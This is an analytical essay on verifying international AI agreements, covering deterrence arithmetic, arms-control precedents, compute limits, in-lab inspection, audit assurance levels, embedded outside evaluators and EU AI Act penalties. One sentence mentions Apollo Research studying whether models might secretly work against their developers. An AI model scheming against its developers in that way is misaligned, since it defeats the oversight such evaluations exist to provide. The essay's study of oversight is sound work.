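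Physical work also takes time. A state that expelled inspectors while it had only reactor fuel could still need weeks to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, whereas a thief could copy an AI model in hours.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Suppose a company or government would gain *G* from cheating successfully but lose *L* if inspectors caught it, and the chance of detection is *p*. On average, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is negative when:

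*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

*p* has to exceed 20 per cent if the loss is four times the gain, 50 per cent if the two are equal, and 80 per cent if the loss is a quarter of the gain. Inspectors who miss most breaches can therefore still deter cheating if the punishment is heavy and likely to follow. If nobody punishes a breach, *L* is close to zero even when everyone can see the breach.

The formula assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain. This is reasonable for a hidden enrichment plant that has not yet produced a bomb, but not for a company that has already used a forbidden model or published its weights. If the cheat keeps *G* even when caught, the condition becomes *p* > *G*/*L*. The first example then requires a detection probability of 25 per cent instead of 20. If the loss is no larger than the gain, even certain detection will not deter anyone.

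Nobody can measure *G* and *L* precisely, and deterrence depends on the cheat's own estimates of them. A government that expects advanced AI to give it permanent military superiority may consider the gain larger than any penalty. The condition also assumes that the cheat cares about the penalty, but the actors in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" would not.

### Why the number of capable actors matters

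Even an actor with good reasons to comply may break a rule through a mistake, a rogue employee or a change of leader. If each of *n* actors has an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year, the chance of a year with no breach is 0.99^*n*. That is 95 per cent for 5 actors but about 0.004 per cent for 1,000, who would average ten breaches a year. For 1,000 actors to have a 95 per cent chance of a year with no breach, each actor's chance of a breach would have to be nearly 200 times lower.

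Even with five actors, the chance of ten years without a breach is only about 60 per cent. How much this matters depends on the harm a breach does. Governments tolerate thousands of breaches of tax law every year because each one does limited damage, but a single release of a catastrophically dangerous model might be too many.

The hardware for the largest training runs is so expensive that few companies can afford to be leading AI developers, even where no government controls chips. This makes it easier for a law to regulate only those companies, even if it doesn't mention chips. If the capability becomes much cheaper to train, or somebody publishes the weights, the same law has to cover far more people.

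### Inspections that reveal too much

Raising the chance of detecting violations usually means letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their arms because the inspections that would prove compliance could also help an enemy fight them.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and another tries to detect it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the *transparency requirement*, the monitoring state must be likely enough to notice cheating. Under the *security requirement*, it must not learn so much from inspections that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep to the deal. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

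The transparency requirement is a fuller version of the deterrence condition. For a deal without inspectors, it is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*W*

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the work. *S* is what the two states together would lose if the deal collapsed. *W* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapon than under punishment. δ is a factor slightly below one that gives less weight to the future.

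Suppose *W* is 10 and *S* is 4, and ignore *k* and δ. Then τ has to be at least 17 per cent if λ is 10 per cent, and at least 37.5 per cent if λ is 20 per cent. Doubling the cheat's chance of quick success therefore more than doubles the monitoring needed. By the same reasoning, a developer that needs only a few days of further training to produce a forbidden model needs much closer monitoring than one that has not yet built a data centre.

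Iraq shows how the two requirements can conflict. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

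This is good evidence about Saddam's motives. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the conflict between transparency and security. That conclusion is much harder to establish, because it depends on whether the American government would have accepted proof of disarmament and left Saddam in power.

States have reached arms agreements when they could check compliance without inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

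In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty used more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

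The problem is also fairly mild for enrichment plants, because they are few, large and slow, and inspectors who visit them learn little about other weapons. Making a bomb from the finished material takes less time and is easier to disguise as work on ordinary explosives, and a state might do it at any of many military bases. Coe and Vaynman think this difference helps explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

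### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might discover. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 cases.

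| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States need intrusive inspections but can often accept them | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. A "dead zone" for agreements |

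It is hard to tell from outside whether nuclear technology is for civilian or military use, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses beyond these, so inspections put few other secrets at risk. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal civilian nuclear technology, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

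The two properties can also change. The United States accepted the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 without inspections because it believed it could recognise a nuclear weapon in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators then failed three times to agree on limits on anti-satellite weapons. Poor relations played a part, but the two governments still signed an agreement in 1979 on missiles, which were easier to identify.

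The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. The comparison therefore fits the record well, but it covers only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe assigned the categories themselves.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the difficulties of controlling it "insurmountable". Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and an inspector who could read that code might also learn about many other products and weapons. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, but other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

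This forecast is too pessimistic about limits on compute. AI was not among the 24 technologies, and the study excluded components such as microprocessors. A limit on every training run above a certain size also covers both military and civilian uses, so there is no need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when governments could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, at enormous cost to the civilian economy. The 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose would likewise sacrifice civilian uses of larger models to make monitoring easier. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those models are.

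A compute limit does not solve the problem that civilian and military uses can share the same hardware. One data centre may serve shoppers, intelligence analysts and an army, so an inspector checking its training runs could learn something about all of them.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In an August 2026 article in the security publication War on the Rocks, Daley applied both theories to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's new models without limiting them.

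To check the declarations, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The same information could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites work on national security. Negotiators could protect these secrets by letting the monitor collect less, but that would leave some uncertainty about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in either country could use that uncertainty to demand more inspections, which would expose more secrets.

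AI tools could improve both detection and spying. A program that finds an undeclared training run in electricity records might also be used to infer a laboratory's research schedule from seemingly harmless reports. Governments would have to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data with better tools in the future.

Daley compares this with the 1963 negotiations on banning all nuclear tests. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

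The proposed remedy is *filterability*, a way to separate proof of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected country could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the missile factory did part of this in the 1980s. Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor is meant to do something similar for training runs. Daley calls it a conjecture that such a method could work for AI against a hostile state.

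Daley argues convincingly that this cycle could happen, but no government has yet monitored a rival's training runs, so nobody knows how severe it would be. The missile negotiators eventually overcame a similar deadlock. Daley's argument is strongest against plans that treat verification as a purely technical problem, because a better detector can also be a better tool for spying.

### Putting inspectors inside AI companies

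In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that governments could start with people and existing records. They propose *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. AI tools would help them search the records.

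Inspections would allow much more precise rules than a limit on chips. An inspector who reads a project's plans and questions the staff can often distinguish research on making a model safer from research on making it more capable, which is impossible with a power meter. Inspectors could also check how long a company lets its AI agents work without supervision, or how much compute it gives to AI systems that design other AI systems.

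Choussat and Khoja accept that the inspectors would learn trade secrets, but think this would change little because employees move between companies and a determined state can already steal what it wants. The companies seem to think they still have secrets worth protecting. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. They would worry far more about a Chinese government inspector. Choussat and Khoja's argument also does little to address military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

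A neutral organisation could help by receiving full access and reporting only whether a company had complied. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and to keep the other side's spies out. The United States used inspection teams in Iraq for spying, which shows why governments might not trust such an organisation.

### Can auditors find a secret project without tracking chips?

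Whole-lab inspection covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about. To rule out others, Choussat and Khoja would audit the main chip suppliers, compare their production and sales with the compute at declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use. They also suggest that if a rival refused inspections, a government could slow it by restricting or sabotaging its chip supply. Their plan requires no new technology, but it relies on hardware controls.

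*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what auditors could find. It proposes four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors test one system for a few weeks and mostly trust what the company tells them. At the highest, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

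| Level | Typical length and rough cost | When it might be ready | Can it reveal undisclosed training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible | No |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | No |
| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Major ones, with adequate records of compute |
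| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Even fairly small ones, using evidence from the hardware |

The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Audits at these two levels would not reveal a secret training run, but at level 3 auditors could detect a major one by accounting for the company's compute. Level 4 would add chips that let auditors verify what was run on them, destructive tests on samples of the hardware, surprise inspections, and rewards for whistle-blowers who report missing compute. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might require level 4.

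All four levels apply to companies that auditors know about. An undeclared government laboratory would have no auditor, however good the system was.

Without chip records, inspectors would depend heavily on defectors and whistle-blowers. They have revealed important secrets, but governments cannot count on them to come forward in time. Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq followed a family dispute, and Vladimir Pasechnik left the Soviet biological weapons programme 17 years after states agreed on the convention banning such programmes.

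Auditors cannot reliably rule out a secret project without tracking chips. Even tracking would not rule one out completely, because roughly a million existing chips might remain unaccounted for, but it would at least give inspectors a total to compare with what companies and governments declare.

### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification, which proposals for AI often treat as one. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control, states check whether others are keeping to limits they have all agreed on. They may use close inspections, as in the 1987 missile treaty, or distant sensors, as in the system that detects nuclear tests.

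An American auditor inside an American AI company does something closer to the first job. The auditor's findings might satisfy customers or the American government, but China would have little reason to rely on an auditor it had not helped choose.

Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, but they still recommend doing the technical work before governments are ready to negotiate. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments. Two years later, a treaty the two governments had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests came into force. The experiments could not have produced the agreement without better relations, but they gave negotiators tested methods to use when relations improved.

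They also see verification as a way to reduce the uncertainty that leads governments to plan for the worst, and it can do that without being perfect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, a deal can hold when detection is not certain.

### What holds the measures of 2026 in place?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun this work.

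According to Reuters, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the hidden material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

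OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. For example, Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

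The criticism seems fair. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and may find bad behaviour that OpenAI missed. But METR cannot tell from assessing one declared run whether OpenAI carried out others that it did not declare.

These arrangements give outsiders much better evidence than a company's own claims. But they rest mainly on contracts, public promises and reputation, and the companies choose their own evaluators. A company that needs the trust of banks and governments might lose a lot by breaking a promise, but one that believes it is about to overtake every rival might lose less.

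The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can satisfy the accord while granting less access than Altman promised 17 days before the signing.

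The European Union's controls have a legal basis in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. From August 2026, the Act as adopted allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

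If a fine of 3 per cent of turnover were the whole loss, it would not deter a breach worth 12 per cent of turnover, even if detection were certain. Losing access to the European market would be a heavier penalty for a company with many customers there. It would matter much less to a developer that gives its model weights away and earns nothing in Europe, and the Commission could not recall copies already downloaded.
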